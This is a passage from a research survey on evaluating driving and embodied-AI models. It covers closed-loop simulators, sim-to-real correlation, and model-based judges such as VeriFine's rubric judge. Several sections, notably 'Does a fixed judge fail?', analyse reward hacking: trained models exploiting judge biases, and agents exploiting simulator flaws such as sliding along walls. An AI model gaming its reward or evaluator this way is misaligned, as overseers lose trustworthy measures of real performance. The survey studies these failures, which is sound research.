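A closed-loop test can still hide the errors it is meant to expose. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examines the controller that turns a model's planned path into steering in Bench2Drive. The controller computes one angle towards a spot about four metres along the model's path and another towards the next point on the route, which the simulator supplies. It uses the second angle when that angle is smaller or when the tracking error is large. In some scenarios this overrode the model in more than half of frames. A controller like this could pull the car in the steering example back into its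 lane without correction from the model.

When the researchers disabled the override, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero. The score of VAD, a similar planner, stayed at about 52. A program that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point scored 48.6 under the standard controller, almost as much as the two planners.

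These figures come from a subset of ten routes, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about five points. The ranking of the three models under the standard controller is therefore unreliable, but UniAD's fall of 34 points is far larger than that variation. The benchmark's comfort score was also flawed. Across eight models, it correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still, so the models that got stuck most often were rated the most comfortable.

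### Real images, a few seconds at a time

NAVSIM avoids artificial images by using recorded drives. In the first version, the model receives the camera images once and makes a single four-second plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies this as an open-loop test with simulation-based scores, because the consequences of the plan never change the model's input.

The second version, for which Cao and colleagues adapted the EPDMS score described earlier, gives the model another set of images. Before any model takes the test, the researchers build a 3D reconstruction of each scene and render camera images from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side. The model plans first from the real images and then again from each rendered position. The final score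 is:

$$s = s_1 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_2^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the score for the first plan, $s_2^{(i)}$ the score for the plan from rendered position $x_i$, and $\hat{x}$ the point where the first plan would have taken the car. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the first plan drifts 1.3 metres to the left, the views from 1 and 1.5 metres to the left count most, and the model has to recover from there.

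When models do badly on the rendered views, the unfamiliar position seems to matter much more than the imperfect rendering. Cao and colleagues compared the two effects using a planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, and 44.2 on rendered images from the shifted positions.

On the public leaderboard in March 2026, DrivoR, the best entry submitted by outside researchers, scored 94.8 for lane keeping on the real images and 56.0 on the rendered ones. The test's design explains part of that drop, because a car that starts two metres from the centre of its lane needs time to get back. But DrivoR's score for avoiding collisions also fell, from 99.1 to 92.3, even though the test excluded starting positions that were already in violation.

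### Reconstructed and generated streets

AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, lets the model drive continuously through reconstructed scenes. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes the first stage, turning the log of a real drive into a 3D scene. At each step of a test, AlpaSim renders what cameras at the car's current position would capture. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that the simulator checks for collisions and lane departures against separate map geometry, so a blurred image can mislead the model but doesn't affect how its driving is scored.

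The images change as the car moves, but the other traffic may not react to it. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an existing driver-assistance model for NVIDIA's public AlpaSim challenge, reports that the models in the challenge drove at ten steps per second while other road users repeated their recorded movements. If the model's car slows down, a replayed car may therefore run into it, as in OmniDrive's simulation.

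Reconstruction also depends on what the cameras captured. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that it struggles to go beyond the recorded corridor or add new content, and proposes using a world model instead, a network that generates the next moments of video. OmniDreams works from a text description of the conditions, a simplified drawing of the lanes and road users, and its own earlier frames. AlpaSim updates the drawing after each action. With about 21,000 hours of driving in its training data, OmniDreams can generate storms or a car with a mattress on its roof. Other road users still follow paths from a source prepared in advance, such as a recording, so they may not give way to the car being tested.

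*X-World 1.6* (2026) uses a world model to reproduce known failures. The simulation starts from a recorded segment shortly before the failure, so that the driving model has time to respond, and then continues with generated images. This is useful for checking whether a new version repeats an old mistake. However, Tang and colleagues warn that models that generate future scenes may produce realistic ones without preserving the geometry or behaviour that safe control needs. If a generated pedestrian drifts half a metre between frames, a correct reasoning trace about the pedestrian's position may appear wrong, or an incorrect trace may appear right.

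### Whether cheap tests predict expensive ones

An eight-second closed-loop run at ten steps per second requires 80 plans from the model. Pseudo-simulation needs about 13 for the same period, and they can run in parallel, although preparing each scene takes one to two hours. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods using 83 planners in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on real traffic data. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.89, so pseudo-simulation scores linearly accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores ($R^2 = 0.8$). Scores based on a single plan from the original position accounted for about 70%. Distance from the human path was almost unrelated to the closed-loop score.

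However, nuPlan gives its planners a detailed map and the correct positions of other road users. The correlation therefore shows that testing from shifted positions predicts how planners behave over a longer drive, but not that the rendered images predict how a camera-based model would perceive the scene. Many of the 83 planners are also variants of the same few designs.

Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for eight camera-based and multi-sensor designs. The two rankings correlated at 0.90. With only eight designs, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, so the rankings are probably related, but how strongly is uncertain. In a separate set of seven designs, path error and driving score correlated at −0.36, which is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

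Progress along the route best predicted the closed-loop ranking (0.83), ahead of avoiding collisions (0.45). Most of the designs avoided nearly all collisions in NAVSIM, so their collision scores differed little. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third overall in NAVSIM, but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, whose effects accumulate. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

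The eight designs include UniAD, whose Bench2Drive score depended heavily on the controller. Agreement between two benchmarks is not very informative if the reference benchmark is unreliable.

### Simulation against the road

Simulated driving should be checked against driving on real roads, where tests are slow and expensive. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of them, using the same driving system in both. The correlation between real and simulated results exceeded 0.9 for the car's closest distance to another vehicle and for its average distance from the centre of the lane.

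A correlation this high lets cheap simulated drives replace some of the real ones. The researchers first measure how the simulator's results relate to the real ones on $n$ paired drives, then use $k$ further simulated drives to sharpen the estimate of the real average. With correlation $\rho$, the variance of that estimate becomes:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{combined}} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}_{\text{road only}}$$

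At intersections, Luo and colleagues had 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones, with a correlation of 0.995 for closest distance. The variance fell by 83%, and they would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision without simulation.

This is strong evidence that the simulator reproduced ordinary drives by one system. It doesn't show that the simulator would rank two models correctly or reproduce the rare drive that ends in a crash. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and may miss safety concerns that depend on the extremes. Evidence from newer world models is weaker. *X-World 1.6*, from November 2026, reports that internal road testers noticed qualitative improvements in a model trained with its simulator, but gives no figures.

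*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. If the simulated world is too easy, it creates false confidence by missing failures that would occur on the road. Faults in the simulation produce false alarms, so engineers spend time on problems that no real car has. Of the 235 studies reviewed, 94% reported some procedure for measuring the gap between simulation and reality or validating a remedy. But only 61 studies reported measures from more than one of four groups: what the sensors receive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. A study that measures only what the sensors receive might show that simulated images look real without showing that a model brakes at the same moment in simulation and on the road.

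### Fail2Drive and the unfamiliar road

Another limit of CARLA's standard scenarios is that models often train on the same kinds of event that later appear in the test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes to measure how much this helps. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA event, and the other changes one thing about that event, for example by replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal. The road, starting points, traffic and goal stay the same.

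The changes fall into 17 classes. Some require the car to do something new, such as wait at a completely blocked road. Others put an unfamiliar obstacle in its lane, alter the appearance of something it must slow down for, or add objects it should ignore. The researchers ran seven learned models three times each. To check that the routes were solvable, they also wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data.

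| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

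*BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test another driving model, gives the formula for the last column, which is the difference between the two success rates divided by the rate on familiar routes. Averaged over the seven learned models, the relative drop was 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Of the five learned models in the table, Orion has the smallest drop, but it also has the lowest success rate on both familiar and changed routes.

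The drop in performance depended heavily on the kind of change. For the four strongest models, a combined measure of driving score and success fell by an average of 53.6% when the car had to do something new, 33.6% when it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and only 7.2% when it had to slow down for something that looked different. Most models handled irrelevant objects well.

In one scenario, a wall blocks the whole road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle there. TransFuser++ failed too, although its lidar measured the solid surface.

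Perception can't explain all of these failures, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects. At roadworks, its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in place. On another route, it swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way. The model had apparently learned to associate cones with changing lanes, but not a general way to tell whether its lane was clear.

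The seven models date from 2022 to 2025, and the results don't show how today's strongest models would do. Gerstenecker and colleagues also do not claim that their figures transfer to real roads, because they regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. A model trained only on real streets might fail in CARLA because the simulated images are unfamiliar, so the claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary applies best to models trained there.

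### Instructions, collisions and real robots

Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2019, loads 3D scans of real buildings. In an instruction-following episode, the robot starts at a fixed position and is given a sentence such as "Go past the sofa, turn left into the hallway and stop at the sink." After each move, typically 25 centimetres forward or a turn of 15 degrees, Habitat renders the new view.

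For $N$ such episodes, the formula for success weighted by path length (SPL), the efficiency measure introduced earlier, is:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\, \ell_i)}$$

$S_i$ is 1 if the robot stops close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the robot reaches the goal after travelling 12.5, it scores 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. If it also hits a chair, it still scores 0.8, because the formula includes only success and distance. Scraping along a wall can raise the score by shortening the path.

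In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian and colleagues ran navigation models in the Habitat simulator and on a real robot in a matching room. With the settings used in a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The models had learned to slide along simulated walls after hitting them, which let them take shortcuts that a real robot couldn't. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

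VLNVerse, a benchmark from December 2025, addresses this weakness by giving the robot a physical body in a simulator with a physics engine, so a chair can block its way. A collision lowers the score only if the measure accounts for it, so collisions need to be counted separately. Zhou and colleagues used VLNVerse for the navigation part of VeriFine.

The gap also varies greatly with what researchers measure. Luo and colleagues tested how closely a four-legged robot followed walking-speed commands, and the correlation between 200 simulated runs and the matching real ones was just 0.07. At that correlation, by their formula, 400 extra simulated runs reduce the variance by less than half a percent. After they trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, the correlation rose to 0.62.

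For robot arms, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong positive correlations between a learned simulator and reality on four tasks, using the same 20 starting arrangements in both. The simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of the tasks. This bias matters less for choosing between models than for estimating how often one will fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) accordingly evaluates simulators mainly by whether they preserve the ranking of models and the kinds of change that make each one fail.

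### Questions and control in one benchmark

Most simulator tests score only how the vehicle or robot acts. *Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can answer questions about the scene. It has 1,149 manually written questions and 58 control tasks for cars in CARLA, drones in the AirSim simulator and robot arms in the RLBench simulator. The questions cover what things are, where they are, how they change over time and how they behave physically.

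During the questions, a separate reference agent controls the body, so every model receives the same views. This makes the answers comparable, but the model's actions don't affect what it sees, despite the benchmark's description of both the questions and the control tasks as closed-loop. In the control tasks, the model controls the body itself, following instructions such as "turn left at the next intersection."

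The scoring rules vary widely in strictness. A numerical answer scores zero if it is off by 1% or more. If a pedestrian is 13.4 metres away, "13.5 metres" gets about 25 points out of 100 and "14 metres" gets none, although either would be accurate enough for most driving decisions. GPT-5 judges the free-text answers. In the more complex control tasks, a model that misses the target can still get up to 50 points for moving closer, so a drone that starts 40 metres away and ends 10 metres away gets 37.5. Models get one attempt at each task. There are about 19 tasks per type of body on average, so a single success or failure can change a control score by around five points.

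Sohn and colleagues tested ten general VLMs and four models specialised for one kind of body. They conclude that spatial and temporal reasoning are the main bottlenecks, and that how well a model's training connects vision and language matters more than its size. However, a model's question score and control score come from different tasks, so high scores on both would not show that the model turned left because of its correct answer about the intersection.

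### A pass and the reason for it

Two Fail2Drive scenarios show that the outcome of a run can be a poor guide to the model's reasoning. When a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead, SimLingo often slowed down but described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It collided in 87% of these runs. Had the pedestrians kept walking at a steady pace, some of these runs might have counted as successes despite the false description. In the other scenario, snow or stickers partly covered a stop sign. SimLingo still recognised the sign and stopped, but too far from the line, and its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%.

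A single pass therefore establishes only that the actions were good enough in that scene. A set of matched runs, like the ones suggested earlier for the robot looking for a kitchen, can establish more. For the junction where the car slows for a pedestrian, a useful set might look like this:

| Change to the run | Result that would support the stated reason |
|---|---|
| None | The car slows slightly |
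| Remove the pedestrian | It holds its speed |
| Replace the pedestrian with a mailbox | It holds its speed |
| Make the pedestrian step out | It stops in time |
| Keep the pedestrian, but replace the trace with one that says the crosswalk is empty | It slows less, or not at all |

The first three runs test whether the car responds to a pedestrian or to any upright object near a crosswalk. The fourth tests whether slowing slightly was enough. Only the last tests whether the written reason affects the action. A safe car might fail it by ignoring the false text, as in Chembu and colleagues' red-light test.

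CARLA can run the whole set of tests. A reconstructed scene that replays its log cannot run the fourth until someone edits the pedestrian's path. Each test also needs several runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the same simulation can produce different outcomes, so a difference between two single runs may not be caused by the pedestrian.

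## Models that judge free-form reasoning

Matched runs can show whether a pedestrian made the car slow down, but nobody can build them for every recorded scene in a training set. Developers who train a model on sentences such as "a pedestrian is standing by the crosswalk and could step out, so slow slightly" need a score for each sentence within a fraction of a second, and they usually get it from another model.

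A reference-based judge compares a model's written reasoning with an answer that a person wrote or checked. A reference-free judge scores the reasoning against the scene itself, including the camera images and the instruction. DriveJudge, from Sun and colleagues, assesses trajectories rather than written reasoning.

### Comparison with a human answer

An early reference-based judge for driving is Lingo-Judge. Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, collected 500 questions about four-second driving clips, each with two correct but differently worded human answers. Lingo-Judge is a small text classifier that takes the question, one human answer and the model's answer, and estimates the probability that the model is right. It does this for both human answers and keeps the higher estimate:

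$$S = \max_{j}\; F(\text{model's answer},\ \text{human answer}_j)$$

It never receives the video.

Lingo-Judge improved on measures that count shared words. One such measure, CIDEr, gave a score of 329 to a model's answer that the traffic lights were red when the human answer was that they were green. It gave 0.11 to "There are no cars driving in my direction" because the human had written only "None". Lingo-Judge gave the first answer a 5% probability of being correct and the second 96%. It could also score the whole test set in about ten seconds, while GPT-4 took more than 13 minutes.

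Marcu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.993 between the Lingo-Judge classifier's scores and human ratings. This compares average scores for 17 sets of answers, so errors on single answers can cancel out. People wrote two of the sets, and their answers were far better than any model's, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. On single answers, Lingo-Judge agreed with people 95% of the time in a held-out test. Agreement fell to 65% for FUYU, a model that writes long and mostly wrong answers. Lingo-Judge rated 45% of FUYU's answers as correct, while people gave them about 18%.

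Lingo-Judge made other mistakes because it could not see the video. When asked what it was doing and why, one model answered that it was slowing down to keep a safe distance from the cyclist ahead. The human answer described turning left at a T-junction, then keeping a safe distance from the cyclists in front. Lingo-Judge rejected the model's answer, although people accepted it.

### When a reference helps

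A correct reference answer gives the judge facts it can't work out, such as which light governs the car's lane. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges have trouble grading answers to questions they couldn't have answered correctly themselves. A weak judge with good human-written references agreed with people better than a stronger judge with machine-written ones did.

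Whether a reference answer helps a judge depends on how many good answers there are. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested judges on seven text datasets, changing only the material each judge received. A reference helped with questions that had a single answer but did harm with news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. Giving the judge the original article made its criticisms more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

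There may be several reasonable ways to respond to a pedestrian at the kerb, such as slowing slightly or moving over to leave more room, whereas the colour of a traffic light has a single answer. Judges that compare responses with a reference can penalise reasonable alternatives. Foutter and colleagues' judge scores responses from 0 to 5, and behaviour that contradicts the reference gets at most 1, even if it is safe.

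References can also be poor, especially when the writer knew what the driver did next, as with *nuReasoning*'s explanations. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* compared machine-written explanations of 100 scenes, produced with and without that knowledge. Two annotators preferred the explanation produced without it in 60.5% of their judgements, preferred the other in 24.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

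*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judge models often disregarded a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This offers some protection against bad references, but it also means that a good reference may fail to correct a mistaken judge.

Judging from the scene can catch errors that don't show up in the text alone. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the best judge without the source material had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, barely above chance, while the worst judge with it reached 0.775. Access to the source material mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In driving, the source material is the scene, so a reference-free judge has to interpret images, which earlier sections showed to be a weakness of these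 models. The judge in *LingoQA* doesn't have to interpret images because it has human reference answers.

*Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) combines the two designs. It gives its judge both the reference and a camera image, with instructions to reject an answer that matches the reference if the image clearly doesn't support it. The news summaries suggest that a judge with both may still rely too much on the reference.

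### VeriFine's criteria

VeriFine, described earlier, trains with a reference-free judge. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, each of which it marks as 1 (met) or 0 (not met).

| Criterion | Driving | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The action fits the driving instruction ($m$) | The move makes efficient progress towards the goal, through sensible exploration or stopping on arrival ($p$) |
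| Safety ($s$) | The action is safe in the observed scene | The move leaves enough clearance to avoid a collision |
| Grounding ($g$) | The reasons rest on visible evidence | The same |
| Completeness ($c$) | The reasons cover everything that matters for the decision | Not scored |
| Causation ($k$) | The reasons correctly explain how those things bear on the action | The same |

The formulas give 60% of the weight to the action and 40% to the explanation. For driving, where an action that doesn't fit the instruction gets no action credit, the score is:

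$$S_{\text{driving}} = 0.6\, m\,\frac{1+s}{2} + 0.4\,\frac{g+c+k}{3}$$

For navigation, it is:

$$S_{\text{navigation}} = s\left(0.6\,p + 0.4\,\frac{g+k}{2}\right)$$

An unsafe driving action that meets every other criterion scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. In navigation, the safety mark multiplies the rest of the score, so an unsafe move scores 0.

| Output | Driving | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
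| Meets every criterion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe, otherwise perfect | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Wrong direction, otherwise perfect | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Good action, but the explanation leaves out something important | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Good action, but the explanation fails every criterion | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At the junction, a trace that mentioned the green light but not the pedestrian would score 0.87 if the judge considered the action safe.

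### Why an unsafe action can score 0.70

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by noting that driving decisions often depend on a few things already in view, while a robot may first have to explore. They therefore want the score for driving to distinguish a model that understood the scene but chose badly from one that understood nothing.

This explains why only driving has a completeness criterion, but not why the two tasks treat safety differently. A robot that correctly reports a wet floor and then crosses it at full speed has also understood the scene but chosen a bad action, and it scores zero. The driving judge returns its five marks separately, so developers could diagnose the model's understanding without giving an unsafe action 70% of the total marks.

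The driving formula can rank a dangerous output above a safe one. An unsafe action with a perfect explanation scores 0.70, while a safe action whose explanation fails all three criteria scores 0.60. In a group of 16 outputs with eight of each, the mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so standard GRPO gives the unsafe outputs an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1. This reversal occurs only when the safe output's explanation is very poor, because meeting one criterion raises its score to 0.73. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the reversal happens.

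How the scores are used may better explain the difference, although the researchers don't offer this explanation. The driving score is a reward, and if unsafe outputs scored zero, the model would learn nothing from a hard scene in which all 16 outputs were unsafe. The navigation judge only selects examples for the model to imitate, so there is little reason to keep an unsafe one. Wrongly marking a safe action as unsafe also has a smaller effect in driving, where it lowers the score by 0.30, than in navigation, where it removes the entire score.

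A different formula could keep these benefits by scaling the scores of unsafe driving actions so that none exceeds 0.5. This would preserve the differences between unsafe actions, and every safe action that fits the instruction would still rank above them.

### A large teacher and a small student

The judge has two versions. One, the teacher, is Claude Opus 5, a large Anthropic model that uses the written rubric. It receives three recent camera frames, the vehicle's motion, the instruction and the output to be judged, and returns marks with a short explanation in about 21 seconds.

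One training run for driving has 2,700 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 1.4 million in total. Judging them one at a time would take the teacher model 335 days. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a student model with two billion parameters on 35,000 examples that the teacher had judged. The student takes 0.07 seconds per output, which reduces the total time to about 27 hours.

The student model gives five scores without an explanation. When versions wrote out their reasoning first, their scores correlated slightly less with people's (0.76 instead of 0.82) and took more than 30 times as long to produce. Training on driving video beforehand raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82.

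With Claude Opus 5 as the teacher throughout, revising the rubric's wording raised the correlation between the teacher's scores and human scores from 0.67 to 0.85. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 or Gemini 3.8, using the same final rubric, brought no clear improvement. However, the revisions were made with Claude Opus 5, so the wording may suit that model best.

### Settling disagreements between people and the judge

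VeriFine alternates between improving the driving model and improving the judge. To improve the driving model, an AI agent uses the judge's marks to find recurring failures, then selects 25,000 training scenes from a pool of 400,000 to address them. The driving model trains on these scenes with the student's score as its reward.

Every 150 steps, the system checks whether the judge has become the obstacle. It compares the change in the judge's average reward, $\Delta R$, with the change in the score from a separate evaluator that stays fixed, $\Delta P$:

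$$G = \left|\Delta R - \Delta P\right|$$

A large $G$ means the reward no longer tracks the fixed score. The system also averages the last four values of $\Delta P$ to detect a plateau. When the judge seems to be limiting progress, the agent collects outputs on which the judge's verdicts are uncertain, inconsistent or especially consequential, and human experts score them.

The agent then proposes up to 20 versions of the rubric per round, changing its instructions and examples. It keeps a change if the judge agrees more closely with people on the new cases and doesn't get much worse on earlier ones. When progress stalls, the experts review the remaining disagreements alongside the judge's marks and explanations. They can correct a mark, clarify a rule or change their own scores. Zhou and colleagues call this coactive calibration.

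Letting people change their scores makes sense because they may have missed a cyclist that the judge detected. But an expert could accept a mistake because the judge's explanation is fluent, which would raise agreement without improving the judge. To guard against this, a different group of annotators scored the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and the researchers then froze those labels. These annotators had been trained for the task, presumably in the same rubric, so high agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as they do, but not that the rubric covers everything that matters.

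### What improved

After the first round of calibration, the student's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on 514 mostly ordinary driving cases. The improved driving model then produced 218 harder cases, including some with pedestrians and obstacles intruding into the car's lane. On these the correlation was 0.07 (95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.20), so the student's scores were almost useless. A second round raised the correlation on the harder cases to 0.74, and a third raised it on both sets together from 0.71 to 0.82. Lingo-Judge reached 0.65 on the combined set, although it was designed to judge short answers to questions, not driving traces.

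Zhou and colleagues trained a new driving model with each version of the judge, always starting from Alpamayo-1.5. They tested the models on 2,772 scenes, and the fixed evaluator compared each explanation with an expert-checked reference. The table gives the evaluator's scores out of 100 and the path errors in metres.

| Training scenes chosen by | Reward from | Reasoning score | minADE₆ | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
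| No further training | – | 60.56 | 1.049 | 2.139 |
| Lingo-Judge | Lingo-Judge | 65.75 | 1.172 | 2.242 |
| Fixed evaluator | Fixed evaluator | 67.70 | 1.164 | 2.235 |
| Chance | First-round judge | 58.71 | 1.349 | 2.594 |
| Chance | Second-round judge | 65.32 | 1.119 | 2.317 |
| Chance | Third-round judge | 68.53 | 1.053 | 2.222 |
| First-round judge | First-round judge | 67.30 | 1.106 | 2.177 |
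| Second-round judge | Second-round judge | 70.59 | 1.078 | 2.139 |
| Third-round judge | Third-round judge | 71.61 | 1.029 | 2.117 |

The reasoning score rose from 60.56 to 71.61. With randomly chosen scenes, it rose by almost ten points between the first-round and third-round judges. This is the clearest evidence that better judges produced better explanations, because only the reward changed. Choosing scenes with the judge added another 8.6 points in the first round but only 3.1 in the third, so selection seems to matter most when the judge is weak.

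The paths improved much less. Training with Lingo-Judge or the fixed evaluator raised the reasoning score by five to seven points but increased ADE by about ten centimetres. Only the final VeriFine model had lower path errors than the original on both measures, by about two centimetres each. No part of the reward scored the path directly, yet the final model's paths didn't get worse. The results don't show that better explanations made the car drive better, and all the tests were open-loop.

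For navigation, the researchers used a two-billion-parameter model and 19,000 examples from simulated buildings. The judge picked 13,000 of these in each round for the model to imitate. The reasoning score rose from 68.09 to 77.59, and the judge's correlation with human scores ended at about 0.85. Many of the judge's test cases were mistakes that another model had inserted, such as a wrong turn. These may be easier to spot than the errors a robot makes by itself.

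### Does a fixed judge fail?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge has to keep changing as the model it scores is trained. As the model improves, its errors change, and the judge misses the new ones because it wasn't trained on them. Training then rewards these errors, and the model gets better at scoring well with the judge instead of at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem by splitting a judge's score for an output $y$ into three parts:

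$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $B$ while the real quality stays the same or falls.

VeriFine's results support the premise that the model improves, since the first round raised the reasoning score by nearly seven points.

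The evidence that the judge's errors change as the model improves is less clear. The hard cases had more difficult scenes than the ordinary ones, and their outputs came from an improved model. The first-round judge may have been just as poor at assessing the original model in those scenes. Testing it on the original model's outputs for the same scenes would separate the two explanations.

Research on text also casts doubt on this premise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and analysed 53,447 cases in which the training judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, but there were more of them with a weak judge. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. A driving judge would make the same mistake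 if it passed a trace as complete when the trace mentioned the traffic light but not the pedestrian.

The correlation of 0.07 is VeriFine's best evidence that a judge can miss the errors of an improved model. However, the researchers looked for cases where the judge and people disagreed, which lowers the correlation. The figure therefore probably understates how well the judge would do on the improved model's typical outputs.

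VeriFine tests the last premise, that training rewards what the judge misses, less than the others. A direct test would keep training one model with the first-round judge and plot that judge's score against an independent score. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a plot, and they restarted each round from the original model. Training with the first-round judge on random scenes did leave the model worse than no training at all. But this shows that a weak judge can do harm from the start, not that a good judge stops working as the model improves. The same judge produced a large improvement when the scenes were carefully chosen.

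Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the missing curve in *Rubric Dropout*, again for text. They trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and evaluated the model every 20 steps with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the scores move in opposite directions.

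But how long a fixed judge remains useful depends on how accurate it was at the start. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met, and measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With a weak training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With a more accurate one, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model was still improving on an outside test when training ended.

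An accurate judge can't make up for a criterion missing from its rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, other judges preferred the original model unless they used the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. VeriFine revises the instructions for each criterion but never adds a criterion, so more calibration won't supply the missing ones. None of its five driving criteria tests whether the planned path matches the text, as NVIDIA's consistency reward does, or covers the whole chain from image to path, as Pinocchio does.

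As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This improved the stronger judge's late scores by up to seven points. The method would need changes for a rubric as short as VeriFine's, because a dangerous action could get full marks in any step that left out safety.

### How independent the scores are

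VeriFine's main result depends on the fixed evaluator, a text classifier built from Lingo-Judge that never receives the images. Zhou and colleagues trained it on about 500,000 pairs of explanations that Claude, GPT and Gemini models had scored with a rubric like the teacher's. If these models share a bias, such as toward traces that list many objects, a driving model could learn it from the reward and also score higher with the evaluator.

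Two results make it less likely that shared bias explains the whole gain. The evaluator's scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.82. The model trained directly on the evaluator's score reached only 67.70, nearly four points below the final VeriFine model. If exploiting the evaluator's biases were the easiest way to raise the score, the model trained on that score should have done better than VeriFine.

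People also rated the explanations that each judge chose from six candidates in 401 separate scenes. The final judge's choices averaged 78.6 out of 100, higher than Lingo-Judge's and the second-round judge's and about the same as the fixed evaluator's. This supports the judge, but it doesn't show how people would rate the trained driving model's explanations, because a different model wrote the candidates. A blind human comparison of the original and final models' explanations would test that more directly.

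The driving data are internal to NVIDIA, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same scenes. The navigation test is small, with 220 decisions. Together with the 182 decisions used during development, they come from only 46 episodes in 28 scenes. If scores varied by about 35 points around their average, the margin of error on each average would be nearly five points. It would be somewhat larger in practice because decisions from the same episode resemble one another. The improvement of 9.5 points is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each decision is scored alone, so the result doesn't show that the robot reached more of its goals.

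### A judge that answers the question first

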